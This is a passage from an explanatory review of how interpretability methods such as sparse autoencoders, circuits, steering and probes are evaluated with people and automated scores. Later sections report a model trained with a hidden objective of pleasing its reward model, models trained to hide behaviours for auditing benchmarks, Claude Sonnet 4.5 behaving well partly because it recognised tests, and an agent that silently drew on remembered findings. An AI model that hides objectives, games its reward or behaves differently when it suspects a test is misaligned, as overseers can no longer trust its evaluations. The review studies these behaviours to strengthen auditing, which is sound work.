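Paulo and Belrose treat human judgement as the standard and accept a language model as a judge only if its scores correlate strongly with people's. They took the intruder test themselves on 56 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When the passages came from the feature's strongest activations, they found it 78% of the time. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

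Claude 3.5 Sonnet then took the test on the same features, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ones. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two human judges' scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, while Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one judge's and 0.69 with the other's. These figures are rough because each feature had only three to five tests.

Claude therefore ranked features much as the people did, though it usually gave them lower scores. Paulo and Belrose welcomed this because it suggests that the model isn't relying on patterns people can't see. But the choice of judge matters a great deal. A small version of Llama 3.1 found the intruder only 27% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the human scores.

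The human judges were the researchers who designed the test, and they already knew what SAE features tend to look like. Their agreement with Claude is good evidence that it can replace them as judges, but weaker evidence that a doctor or an auditor would see the same patterns.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* also found that language model scores correlate with human scores in vision models. But its language model, which worked from written captions of the images, explained features and predicted activations better than people did. The published comparison covers only two features. If the result holds more widely, a high automated score would show that a language model can use an explanation, but a person might not be able to use it.

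An automated score is still a proxy, but researchers have partly validated it with people, which is more than they have done for reconstruction error.

### Random networks and random features

An automated score can be high even if the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea behind the 2018 check on saliency maps to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers. They then trained SAEs on the activations of both the trained and the random networks, sampled 100 features from each SAE, and scored them mainly with the fuzzing test.

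In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. To show that the test could produce a bad score, Heap and colleagues also fed a trained network new random noise each time a word appeared, in place of the word itself, and the scores were near chance. In smaller models, the trained networks had a clearer advantage, which fits an earlier finding that automated scores differed between trained and random one-layer networks.

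Heap and colleagues suggest that language is already sparse, since any particular word is rare, and that a random network may preserve or even amplify this sparsity. The features of random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while those of trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. An explanation like "responds to the word Tuesday" scores well because it is clear and any judge can apply it, but it reveals almost nothing about what the network learned.

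The fuzzing score measures whether a reader can recognise what activates a feature, but an SAE's average score is not evidence that its features reflect anything the network learned in training. Loss recovered does not help compare trained and random networks either, because a random network predicts text very badly with or without an SAE. Heap and colleagues do not conclude, however, that SAEs miss what trained networks learn.

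Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. In one version they froze the decoder at its random starting values and trained the rest, and in another they froze the encoder. In a third, they let the decoder's directions move as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

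They then compared these SAEs with fully trained ones on four measures. Two were explained variance and a detection-style test with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The other two, sparse probing and causal editing, come from SAEBench, a benchmark by Adam Karvonen and colleagues whose tests include reconstruction, automated interpretability and tasks that use the features. Sparse probing finds the feature that best separates texts with and without a given property, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately a simple classifier can use it. Causal editing swaps feature values between two inputs to change one fact without changing others. For example, the edited model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak.

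| Measure | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These headline figures from Korznikov and colleagues make the constrained SAEs look more random than they were. The looser version came closest to full training overall, and a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves plenty of room for learning, since a direction of length 1 can keep that similarity and still gain a new component of length 0.6. When the directions could not move at all, explained variance fell to 0.58 and causal editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

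The evidence against sparse probing is stronger. In one comparison, an SAE with completely frozen directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. They recommend their constrained SAEs as a baseline that any new design should clearly beat, and say their results count against current evaluation methods, not SAEs in general.

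### Would the same feature get the same score again?

Automated scores also depend on choices unrelated to the SAE. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time: the text dataset, the random sample of passages from it, the language model that wrote the explanations, or the wording of the explanations. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they tested purity, which measures whether a feature's strongest activations fall on the concept in its explanation.

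To measure reliability, they used the intraclass correlation, which is the variance between features divided by the total variance:

*reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance from rescoring)*

If real differences between features have a variance of 0.03 and rescoring adds a variance of 0.01, the reliability is 0.75, which researchers usually consider good. When reliability is near 0, the scores are almost useless for telling features apart. Estimates can also fall slightly below 0. The table gives the results for Pythia-160M.

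| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model writing the explanations | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the explanations | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The random draw is the most worrying row, because a feature's quality shouldn't depend on it. When features were scored by simulation, detection or purity, the ten best features from two different draws overlapped about as much as they would by chance. Disagreement between collections of texts is harder to interpret, since a feature for computer code may deserve a low score on Wikipedia. But the scores also disagreed between two collections of general text.

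Across four collections, the mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, while individual features moved up and down the ranking. A researcher who reports only the mean would not notice these shifts, but one who selects the highest-scoring features to study may be choosing them largely by luck.

The choices in the scoring procedure also accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did, on every test and for both models. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of SAE for less than 7%. When two papers report different scores for their SAEs, the difference may come from the texts each team happened to use.

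Van der Ben and colleagues used only one judge model and one layer of each network, and their samples contained between 100 and 267 features. Reliability can also be low when features are all about equally good, because there is little real difference to detect. They did not include the intruder test, so its good agreement with people may or may not survive a similar check. Heap and colleagues relied on fuzzing, the test that van der Ben and colleagues found unreliable under every change. The effect on Heap and colleagues' work is probably small, because they compared overall scores, which are more stable than scores for single features.

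Van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report the texts they used, how they sampled them, the number of random draws, the model that wrote the explanations, and at least one measure of stability. Doshi-Velez and Kim's reporting list has no comparable items, probably because they were thinking of proxies such as sparsity, which have the same value every time they are measured.

### Features that miss what they seem to detect

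Suppose an SAE feature appears to detect harmful requests. Every passage that activates it contains one, so a judge can easily describe the feature and it scores well. But the feature may be inactive on many other harmful requests. Standard automated tests will rarely reveal this, because they compare passages that activate the feature with passages that don't, and few of the latter are likely to contain a harmful request.

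Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this gap in an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they showed a language model 15 passages that activate the feature and asked for ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

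A feature might have failed to activate only because the language model wrote bad passages, so Tian and colleagues asked people to compare 62 of the failed passages with ones that did activate the feature. The judges, who didn't know where each passage came from, rated 79% of the failed passages "indistinguishable" from the feature's usual examples, compared with 83% of real passages that activated it. The passages were therefore a fair test, and the features should have activated on them.

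The 6% may be an underestimate. Tian and colleagues could test only features that were active often enough and that still responded to shortened versions of their own examples. This excluded 79% of the features they sampled, and they acknowledge that the exclusion may have favoured simpler features.

One cause is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. A feature for mathematics may stay inactive on algebra because the SAE also has an algebra feature, and the training penalty is lower when only one of them is active.

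Sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew larger, even though larger SAEs tend to do better on reconstruction and automated interpretability. A researcher who chose the SAE with the best standard scores could therefore end up with less sensitive features, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a feature to warn them when something occurs.

### Google DeepMind's verdict on its own metrics

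Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and in December 2025 it published a critical account of that work. The team had judged its progress mainly by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. A new SAE design counted as an improvement if it approximated the model better with the same number of active features. The team made progress by this measure. An SAE with no error would be excellent but is unrealistic, and nobody could say how low the error had to be or what reducing it short of zero implied about an SAE's usefulness.

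The team concluded that it would have progressed much faster if it had measured success on concrete tasks, including some on which SAEs did worse than expected. It made SAEs a lower priority but still considers them useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model.

Researchers would have found this mistake if they had strictly applied Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition that a proxy first be validated with people. They would have had to show that people understand more, or do a task better, with a lower-error SAE than with a higher-error one. But SAEs for language models were immature in 2023, so the 2017 paper's exception for immature methods allowed researchers to keep developing new SAE designs and comparing them on an unvalidated score.

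The DeepMind team's remedy also differs from the 2017 one. Its proxy tasks, in Nanda's sense, need not involve a person. A feature that reliably detects harmful requests could do well on such a task even if nobody understood how it worked. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted a proxy to show how well people can understand a system, so success on that task would not be enough to validate a proxy in their sense.

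## Have people understood or used features and circuits when put to the test?

Some researchers have tested whether people can understand a network's internal parts, for example by asking them to predict which images activate a unit. Others have tried to use features and circuits for practical tasks, such as changing a language model's output or finding out whether it hides something, but few studies have done both.

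### Predicting which image activates a unit

Each unit in an image network responds strongly to some images and weakly to others. To show what a unit responds to, researchers often create a feature visualization, a synthetic image that they adjust step by step to make the unit as active as possible. Without constraints the result looks noisy, so they also adjust it to look more natural. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether these images help people understand a unit.

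Borowski and colleagues showed participants reference images that activated a unit of GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, very strongly or very weakly. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit strongly. The researchers call this forward simulation and credit the idea to Doshi-Velez and Kim, although participants predict activity inside the network instead of its output. The test is human-grounded, and guessing would give a score of 50%.

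| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | close to 50% |
| Synthetic images | 82% |
| Natural photographs | 92% |
| A single synthetic image | 65% |
| A single natural photograph | 73% |

The team included natural photographs as a simple baseline, but they worked better than the synthetic images. People were also more confident with the photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. If the team had compared the synthetic images only with guessing, this popular method would have looked like a clear success.

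The condition with no reference images is a baseline without internal access, because participants saw only the two photographs. They did little better than chance, so the correct answers in the other conditions came from information about the unit.

The first experiment had only ten participants, and the second, which produced the single-image results, had 23. In the second, there was no significant difference between lay people and participants who knew this type of network. Units that researchers had picked for their clear visualizations were only slightly easier than random ones, which is some evidence that published examples are not wildly unrepresentative.

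Borowski and colleagues designed the task to get the best possible performance. They took the photographs from the two extremes of activation, so a score of 92% doesn't mean people could predict the unit's response to an ordinary image.

### Are newer networks easier to understand?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same task to compare nine networks. They had two reasons to expect scale to improve interpretability. Networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, so they may rely on features that people recognise. Larger networks have more units, so they may not need to pack several features into one unit.

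The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some had trained on a million images and others on 400 million. The team chose 84 units at random from each network. More than 1,900 people recruited on Mechanical Turk gave over 130,000 answers, and thirty people saw each unit.

With natural photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every network, although the networks' own accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did worse. Most of the differences with natural photographs were not significant, so Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that scale made no practical difference and did not claim to have proven a decline.

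Synthetic images were again less helpful than photographs on every network. They helped more on a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input than on its ordinary version.

Scores also fell sharply when the team replaced the most extreme photographs with ones that activated the units less strongly. The 80% therefore describes people's understanding of a unit's strongest responses. Most participants didn't understand what the unit does the rest of the time, and the test didn't cover how it affects the network's answer.

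These results concern single units, and SAEs were meant to provide clearer ones.

### Do people find SAE features clear?

In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) aimed to stop the sparsity penalty from making an SAE understate how active its features are. In the earlier example of the activation (3, 4), the penalty lowered the best feature's strength from 5 to 4.95.

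A gated SAE has one part that determines whether a feature is active and another that estimates how strongly. The penalty applies only to the first part. This design needed about half as many active features for a similar quality of reconstruction.

The team then asked expert raters to judge features from both designs in a small double-blind study. The raters found the two comparably interpretable, and the team could not establish whether either was better. This comparison is close to the check that a proxy measure needs before anyone relies on it. The large gain on the computed scores did not produce a clear gain in the raters' judgments, though the study was too small to rule one out. The raters also judged features one at a time, so the study didn't test whether a person can follow an activation more easily when it contains half as many features.

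*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of making pictures of SAE features in image networks. MACO adjusts an image to activate the feature. DiffExplainer searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce pictures that activate it. EnergyDPS, the paper's own method, uses the feature's activation to guide an image generator directly.

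Four people and two AI models rated the pictures for 100 features, without knowing which method made them. For each feature and method, they saw four pictures, described what the pictures had in common, and scored how clear it was from 1 to 4.

| Method | Four people (average) | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-flash-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

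All the raters preferred EnergyDPS, and their descriptions of its pictures were also the most alike. The gap of about one point between EnergyDPS and the other methods is large for a four-point scale, but a rating doesn't show that a description is right. Nobody used the descriptions to predict which new images would activate the feature, as participants did in the experiments on GoogLeNet. The scoring also gave higher marks to visually informative pictures, which favours a method designed to keep its pictures close to natural images.

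The ratings did not include natural photographs, even though Zhou and colleagues already had the four that activate each feature most and used them to set a target for the other methods. Given what Borowski and colleagues found, natural photographs are the most important baseline.

Other recent studies of this kind use people mainly to check an automated score. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers with SAE experience rated how plausible the explanations of 40 features were, without seeing the automated scores or each other's ratings. Their ratings were within one point of each other on 92.5% of the features, and the automated score agreed with each of them on more than 92% of pass-or-fail decisions. In *C²R* (2026), three people predicted when 30 features would be active. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time, but the resulting feature scores had a correlation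 of only 0.74. This can happen because a few disagreements are enough to change the features' ranking when most of them do well.

All of these studies are human-grounded. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, also use "human-grounded" for a method that needs no user study. They measure how well SAE features match concepts that people have already labelled in images, then check the match with pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute. Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 definitions, this test is functionally-grounded, though it relies on labels from people. The test is useful, and it showed that adding features to an SAE can make the match worse. But a feature can match a label such as "red wing" even if nobody can use the feature.

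### When many features get the same label

A reader may learn very little from an accurate label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalyses 722 features from two language models that experts had labelled by hand for earlier research on circuits. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features in 18 layers.

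Someone who reads the label "plural nouns" could probably predict when any of the 101 features is active, so each feature would do well on tests that ask a judge to recognise its examples. But the label would not help that person say how the 101 features differ, or which one to change to alter the model's grammar. Part of the problem may be that the experts wrote brief notes for their own use, since the labels averaged about three words.

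### Can beginners use these methods?

Most tools for studying a network's internals require programming. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that lets people without training in AI use two research methods on a language model with 70 billion parameters.

PatchLens lets users apply two techniques, the logit lens and activation patching. A language model's last step turns its internal state into a prediction of the next token, and the logit lens applies that step to the states in earlier layers too. PatchLens shows the results as a grid, with a row for each token of the prompt, a column for each layer, and the top-ranked token in each cell. For activation patching, the user gives the model two unfinished sentences, one about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands and one about the city where the Colosseum stands, then drags a cell from the first sentence's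 grid to the second's. If the user moves the right state, the model's answer to the Colosseum prompt changes from Rome to Paris.

Lincroft and colleagues first held a workshop with thirteen philosophy graduate students, who used the logit lens in a programming notebook. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting in their own prompts. They struggled to tell whether these were general patterns, and one was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions".

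In the main experiment, 61 people without formal AI training used either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to how language models are built. They then answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how these models produce text. The experiment is closest to an application-grounded test because beginners are the intended users. It resembles Doshi-Velez and Kim's example of judging homework hints by a later exam.

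| Result | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly, of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Confidence in explaining the material, of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Mental demand, of 10 (median) | 7 | 8 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Mentioned trouble using the interface | 35% | 10% |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background | 10% | 45% |

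The 95% confidence interval for the difference in correct answers runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens, so the difference could be due to chance, and a large benefit from PatchLens is unlikely. About a quarter of the difference came from one question that used the word "weights", which only Transformer Explainer teaches.

PatchLens users were slightly more confident even though they answered fewer questions correctly. The difference in confidence is small and uncertain, but it fits the fraud experiments, where analysts were most confident with the explanations that helped them least.

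PatchLens clearly changed what people did. Its users wrote 78 different prompts from scratch, while the Transformer Explainer group wrote one. Many of the 78 reused a form from the tutorial with new content, such as asking the model to recall a favourite pet instead of a favourite colour. However, PatchLens users had to run a prompt to see anything, while Transformer Explainer starts with an example on the screen.

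The experiment had no group without a tool and no test beforehand, so it can't show how much people learned from either tool. The questions were also about language models in general, so it is still unclear whether a beginner can use a patching result to judge a particular model correctly.

Experts have tried similar tools on a smaller scale. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that lists SAE features alongside a text classifier's error rate on the texts that activate each feature. A high rate could lead a researcher to a type of text the classifier handles badly. Five doctoral students in interpretability tried the tool in a pilot, which tested its usability but not whether it helped them find more of the classifier's faults.

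### Does finding a fact show where to change it?

Suppose a language model completes "The Space Needle is in" with "Seattle", and a researcher wants it to say "Paris". Some editing methods change the weights in a single layer, so the researcher has to choose a layer, and the obvious choice is the one where the network stores the fact. In causal tracing, researchers garble the words "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answers "Seattle", then restore the original activations one layer at a time to see which layer brings the answer back.

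In 2023 Hase and Bansal, working with Been Kim and Asma Ghandeharioun, tested whether the layer that tracing picks out is the best one to edit. Edits could succeed in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact, and tracing results added almost nothing to a baseline that predicted an edit's success from the layer's position alone. This was a functionally-grounded test, with researchers who edit models as the intended users.

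*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) counts model editing among the concrete, tested successes of interpretability research, because ideas about how networks store facts led researchers to the editing methods. That can be true even if measuring where a particular fact is stored doesn't help anyone edit it. The layer that tracing identifies may be one of several places where a change can alter the answer.

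### Steering compared with simply asking

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. In steering, they add a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. If the feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge, the model starts to bring up the bridge.

Prompting can also make a model talk about a bridge. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour). Another language model judged whether each response contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. SAE features were not competitive, and according to Orgad and colleagues, prompting and fine-tuning often outperformed the interpretability methods.

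The test was functionally grounded because no people took part, and the intended user was a developer who wants to control a model. Such a developer needs to see a comparison with prompting, which requires no access to the model's internals. Steering may still be useful where prompting works poorly, for example when the researcher doesn't want the model to know what is being changed.

### SAE features as detectors

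Companies want to use a model's activations to detect things such as whether a user's request is harmful. The simple approach is a linear probe, a linear classifier that takes the activations as its inputs. The alternative is to convert the activations into SAE features first and build the classifier on those.

In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE-based classifiers with simpler methods on a large collection of classification tasks. They focused on conditions where a small number of meaningful features should help most: few training examples, very uneven classes, mislabelled examples, and test data unlike the training data. The SAE-based classifiers did better on some tasks, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results.

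The Google DeepMind team that later made SAEs a lower priority found much the same in 2025 when it tried to detect harmful requests. Simple probes did better than classifiers built on SAE features, especially on types of request that were not in the training data. A specific feature that does not activate on some of the inputs it should detect would produce this kind of failure.

Both comparisons were functionally-grounded, and the intended user was an engineer who monitors a model. The simpler classifiers also used the model's activations, so the results are evidence against SAE features but not against looking inside the model. A baseline without internal access would be a classifier that reads only the text of the request. The studies also tested only accuracy. Another supposed advantage of SAE features is that people can read them, and testing that requires human participants.

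### Searching a model for a hidden objective

An auditing game is much closer to the real use of interpretability. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. The model had learned to do whatever it believed the system that scored its training answers would favour, including odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The researchers then asked several teams who knew nothing about the objective to find out what was wrong with the model.

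All but one of the teams succeeded, using methods including SAE features, searches of the training data, and ordinary conversations with the model. The team that failed could only send the model prompts and read its replies.

The game counts as application-grounded because expert auditors did a realistic version of their job. The unsuccessful team worked without internal access, but it was not a controlled baseline because it also lacked the training data, which the other teams could search for clues. With only one such team, nobody can separate the effect of missing internals from the effect of missing data or the team's skill. The game is good evidence that auditors do better with more access, but weak evidence that features made the difference.

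The problem the auditors solved resembles the asthma rule. In both cases a model scored well in training for a reason nobody had intended, and people had to recognise that the reason was bad. Unlike the pneumonia team, the auditors had the advantage of knowing there was something to find.

### Suppressing a model's awareness of tests

Anthropic used interpretability methods on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. Safety tests place a model in invented situations and record whether it misbehaves, but Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that a situation looked like a test. Its good behaviour might have depended on recognising the tests.

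Researchers looked for directions in the model's activations connected with recognising a test, suppressed them, and ran some of the tests again. The model misbehaved more often. So its good results in the ordinary tests appear to have come partly from its awareness that it was being tested, which is useful to know when deciding whether to release it.

Suppressing any direction can damage a model and make it behave worse for reasons unrelated to tests. The relevant comparison is therefore with suppressing other directions to the same degree.

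This work was application-grounded in that the users were the company's own auditors and the decision was real. But nobody measured how well the auditors judged the model with and without the method, so it was not an experiment on them. An auditor without access to the model's internals could make the situations more realistic, but would have trouble checking whether the model still silently suspected a test. A prompt is a weak substitute for the method here, because telling a model that it isn't being tested may make it more suspicious.

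### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. The team looked for concepts as directions in the program's activations, and kept those that differed from what appears in human games and that another network could learn from examples.

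They then gave chess grandmasters puzzles based on these concepts. The grandmasters first tried some puzzles on their own, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried a new set, on which they did better. Orgad and colleagues cite this work and Anthropic's audit as examples of interpretability leading to a concrete, tested result.

The study is application-grounded, with some of the best possible users, and it measures their performance rather than their opinions. Its weakness is that it has no comparison group. Grandmasters might also improve by studying strong AlphaZero moves chosen without looking inside the network, or by getting used to the puzzles. A comparison group that did the same puzzles and studied such moves would show what the concepts contributed.

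### When the user is an AI agent

Companies increasingly want AI agents to do interpretability research, which changes who needs to understand a feature or a circuit. The 2017 taxonomy has categories for tests with human participants and tests with no participants, but not for tests with AI participants. If an agent stands in for a person, as language model judges do in automated scoring, researchers first have to show that it behaves as people do. If the agent is the intended user, a test with the agent is a test with a real user, even though no human takes part.

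AuditBench, released in 2026, belongs to the second case. It turns the auditing game into a benchmark in which an AI agent uses different sets of tools to investigate many models that researchers have trained to hide various behaviours. The agent did best with tools that only query the model from outside. Tools that read internals helped in some cases, but several tools that had looked good when researchers tested them alone did not improve the agent's auditing. Hase and Bansal found something similar with students, who rated some explanations highly but did not predict the model's behaviour any better with them.

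In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the job of a circuit researcher. The agent received a list of the components in a circuit and had to work out what each one does. It proposed several hypotheses, chose experiments such as activation patching, read the results and repeated the process, using about 14 tool calls for each component. Claude then grouped the components by function.

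The team scored the explanations by comparing them with those that human researchers had published for six circuits. A second language model, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's explanations to the most similar published one. The agent did fairly well, but so did a much simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanations in one go. Letting the agent design its own experiments did not consistently improve the results.

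Haklay and colleagues then found reasons to distrust the comparison, including that the published explanations were sometimes wrong. Researchers had described one component of the Pythia-160M language model as attending to the previous token, but on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that accurately reported this would be marked down for disagreeing with the published explanation.

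The comparison is also based only on the final answer, so the agent and the simpler system could get the same score even though only the agent could test its ideas. It had tried them on new kinds of sentence, for instance by replacing the people with companies.

The most serious problem was that Claude could recall published findings. When the team asked Claude about the circuit that picks the right name in a sentence, it listed the components by number and described their roles without running any experiments. The circuit is famous, and Claude had evidently read about it. During the research, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task and mostly avoided the published terminology, so the team would have missed the problem without asking. For another circuit, Claude guessed an explanation close to the published one without appearing to remember it.

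Asking Claude to explain a circuit without any experiments is the agent's version of a baseline without internal access, and a high score on it would make the whole test uninformative. Haklay and colleagues approached this from another direction by corrupting the evidence. They mixed the real experimental results with shuffled ones:

*result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result*

At α = 0 the system sees the true results, and at α = 1 it sees only shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed at moderate levels of noise, then dropped substantially once α passed 0.7. The experiments evidently mattered, because noise would have made little difference if Claude had relied on memory alone. But the steady accuracy at lower noise levels could mean either that Claude could still interpret the noisy results correctly or that it used memory to compensate for them. The team ran this check on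 only one task.

They also proposed a score that needs no published answer. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The size of the change gives a distance between any two components, and a good grouping puts components close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups. For each component, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. Its score is

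*(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)*

which runs from −1 to 1. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.4, the score is 0.5. The table shows the average for each grouping.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Simpler system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the right name, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Picking the right name, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Completing acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
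| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking which box holds what | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The human researchers' published groups scored best on four of the five circuits and tied on the other, so by this measure the agents are further behind than the comparison with published explanations suggested. Even the published groups are not very distinct, scoring at most 0.21. On four of the five circuits, groupings that scored higher also tended to agree more with the published ones, which gives the measure some support.

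This score is functionally-grounded, and an agent can't get a good score by reciting a famous paper's terminology. But it measures only the grouping, so an agent could group exactly the right components and still describe their job wrongly. To catch that error, somebody would have to use the description to predict what the components do on new sentences.

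## Should work on a network's internals be judged by its use to people?

The chess study and Anthropic's audit judged features by what people could do with them. The scores for circuits and SAEs mostly measure how well a description matches the network. Since late 2025, several groups have argued over which kind of measure should define success.

### Judging research by the decisions it leads to

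Orgad and colleagues call research on a model actionable if its findings guide actions toward a goal outside interpretability. They define an action as a human decision that nobody would have made without the finding.

One proposal is to rate interpretability research on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify an action, from a vague hope that the work "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is how good the evidence is that the action works. Suppose a researcher finds a feature that becomes active when a medical chatbot invents a drug dose. Saying only that this may improve safety would score low on both scales. A rule that sends the answer to a pharmacist whenever the feature's strength exceeds 3 would be concrete but untested. Validating it would require counting dosing errors with and without the rule.

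Orgad and colleagues rate the circuit for picking the right name in GPT-2 Small low on both scales, though they call such exploratory work essential to the field. They rate model editing, the chess lessons and Anthropic's audit highest. The chess study's rating seems generous, since it had no comparison group.

They also object to "grading on a curve", meaning comparing interpretability methods only with each other. Someone who uses SAE features to make a model refuse harmful requests should compare the result with a well-written prompt and a small amount of fine-tuning, because the method's value is what it adds to those simpler options. They want to know whether the change leaves the model's other abilities intact and whether the finding holds for other models.

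Orgad and colleagues blame the shortage of such work on incentives. They say that conferences accept papers that offer only a new method, and that reviewers may dismiss applications as engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who considered the work insufficiently actionable.

They cite the 2017 paper as a warning that without clear criteria, researchers may prefer methods that appeal to intuition over ones that are useful in practice. This is partly their own interpretation. Doshi-Velez and Kim criticised reliance on intuition mainly because it gives no way to compare methods or predict where they will work.

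Orgad and colleagues say they depart from the 2017 paper by focusing on the decisions and interventions that findings make possible. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because application-grounded evaluation already measures results such as errors caught. The two approaches differ most clearly when a developer uses a finding to improve a model. Orgad and colleagues can count the improvement as success, while Doshi-Velez and Kim would still want to know whether a person understands the model. Conversely, someone who can predict a model's output has passed one of the 2017 paper's tests but hasn't yet made a decision.

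One difficulty is that useful ideas may not look useful at first. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that certain layers of a language model work like a lookup table, matching patterns in the text to stored information. They recommended no action, but later researchers drew on the idea when they developed model editing. Orgad and colleagues accept such cases and don't demand immediate uses from every project, but this means a reviewer can't use their scales to decide which of today's impractical projects deserve support.

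### Tasks that stand in for a distant goal

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, proposes a way to keep research tied to a goal. The team wants artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, to go well. Nobody can study such systems yet, so the team picks an intermediate goal, which it calls a North Star, and then a proxy task that researchers can attempt on today's models.

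For example, the North Star might be to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, and the proxy task might be to suppress this behaviour in a current model that shows it. Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits this pattern. Suppressing the model's awareness of tests raised its measured rate of misbehaviour from 0% to about 8%.

In the 2017 paper, a proxy stands in for the quality of an explanation, whereas Google DeepMind's team uses "proxy task" to mean a task that stands in for a goal. Such a task can involve people, and success at it need not involve an explanation. For example, the team counts the search for a model's hidden objective as a proxy task, although it is application-grounded in the 2017 taxonomy.

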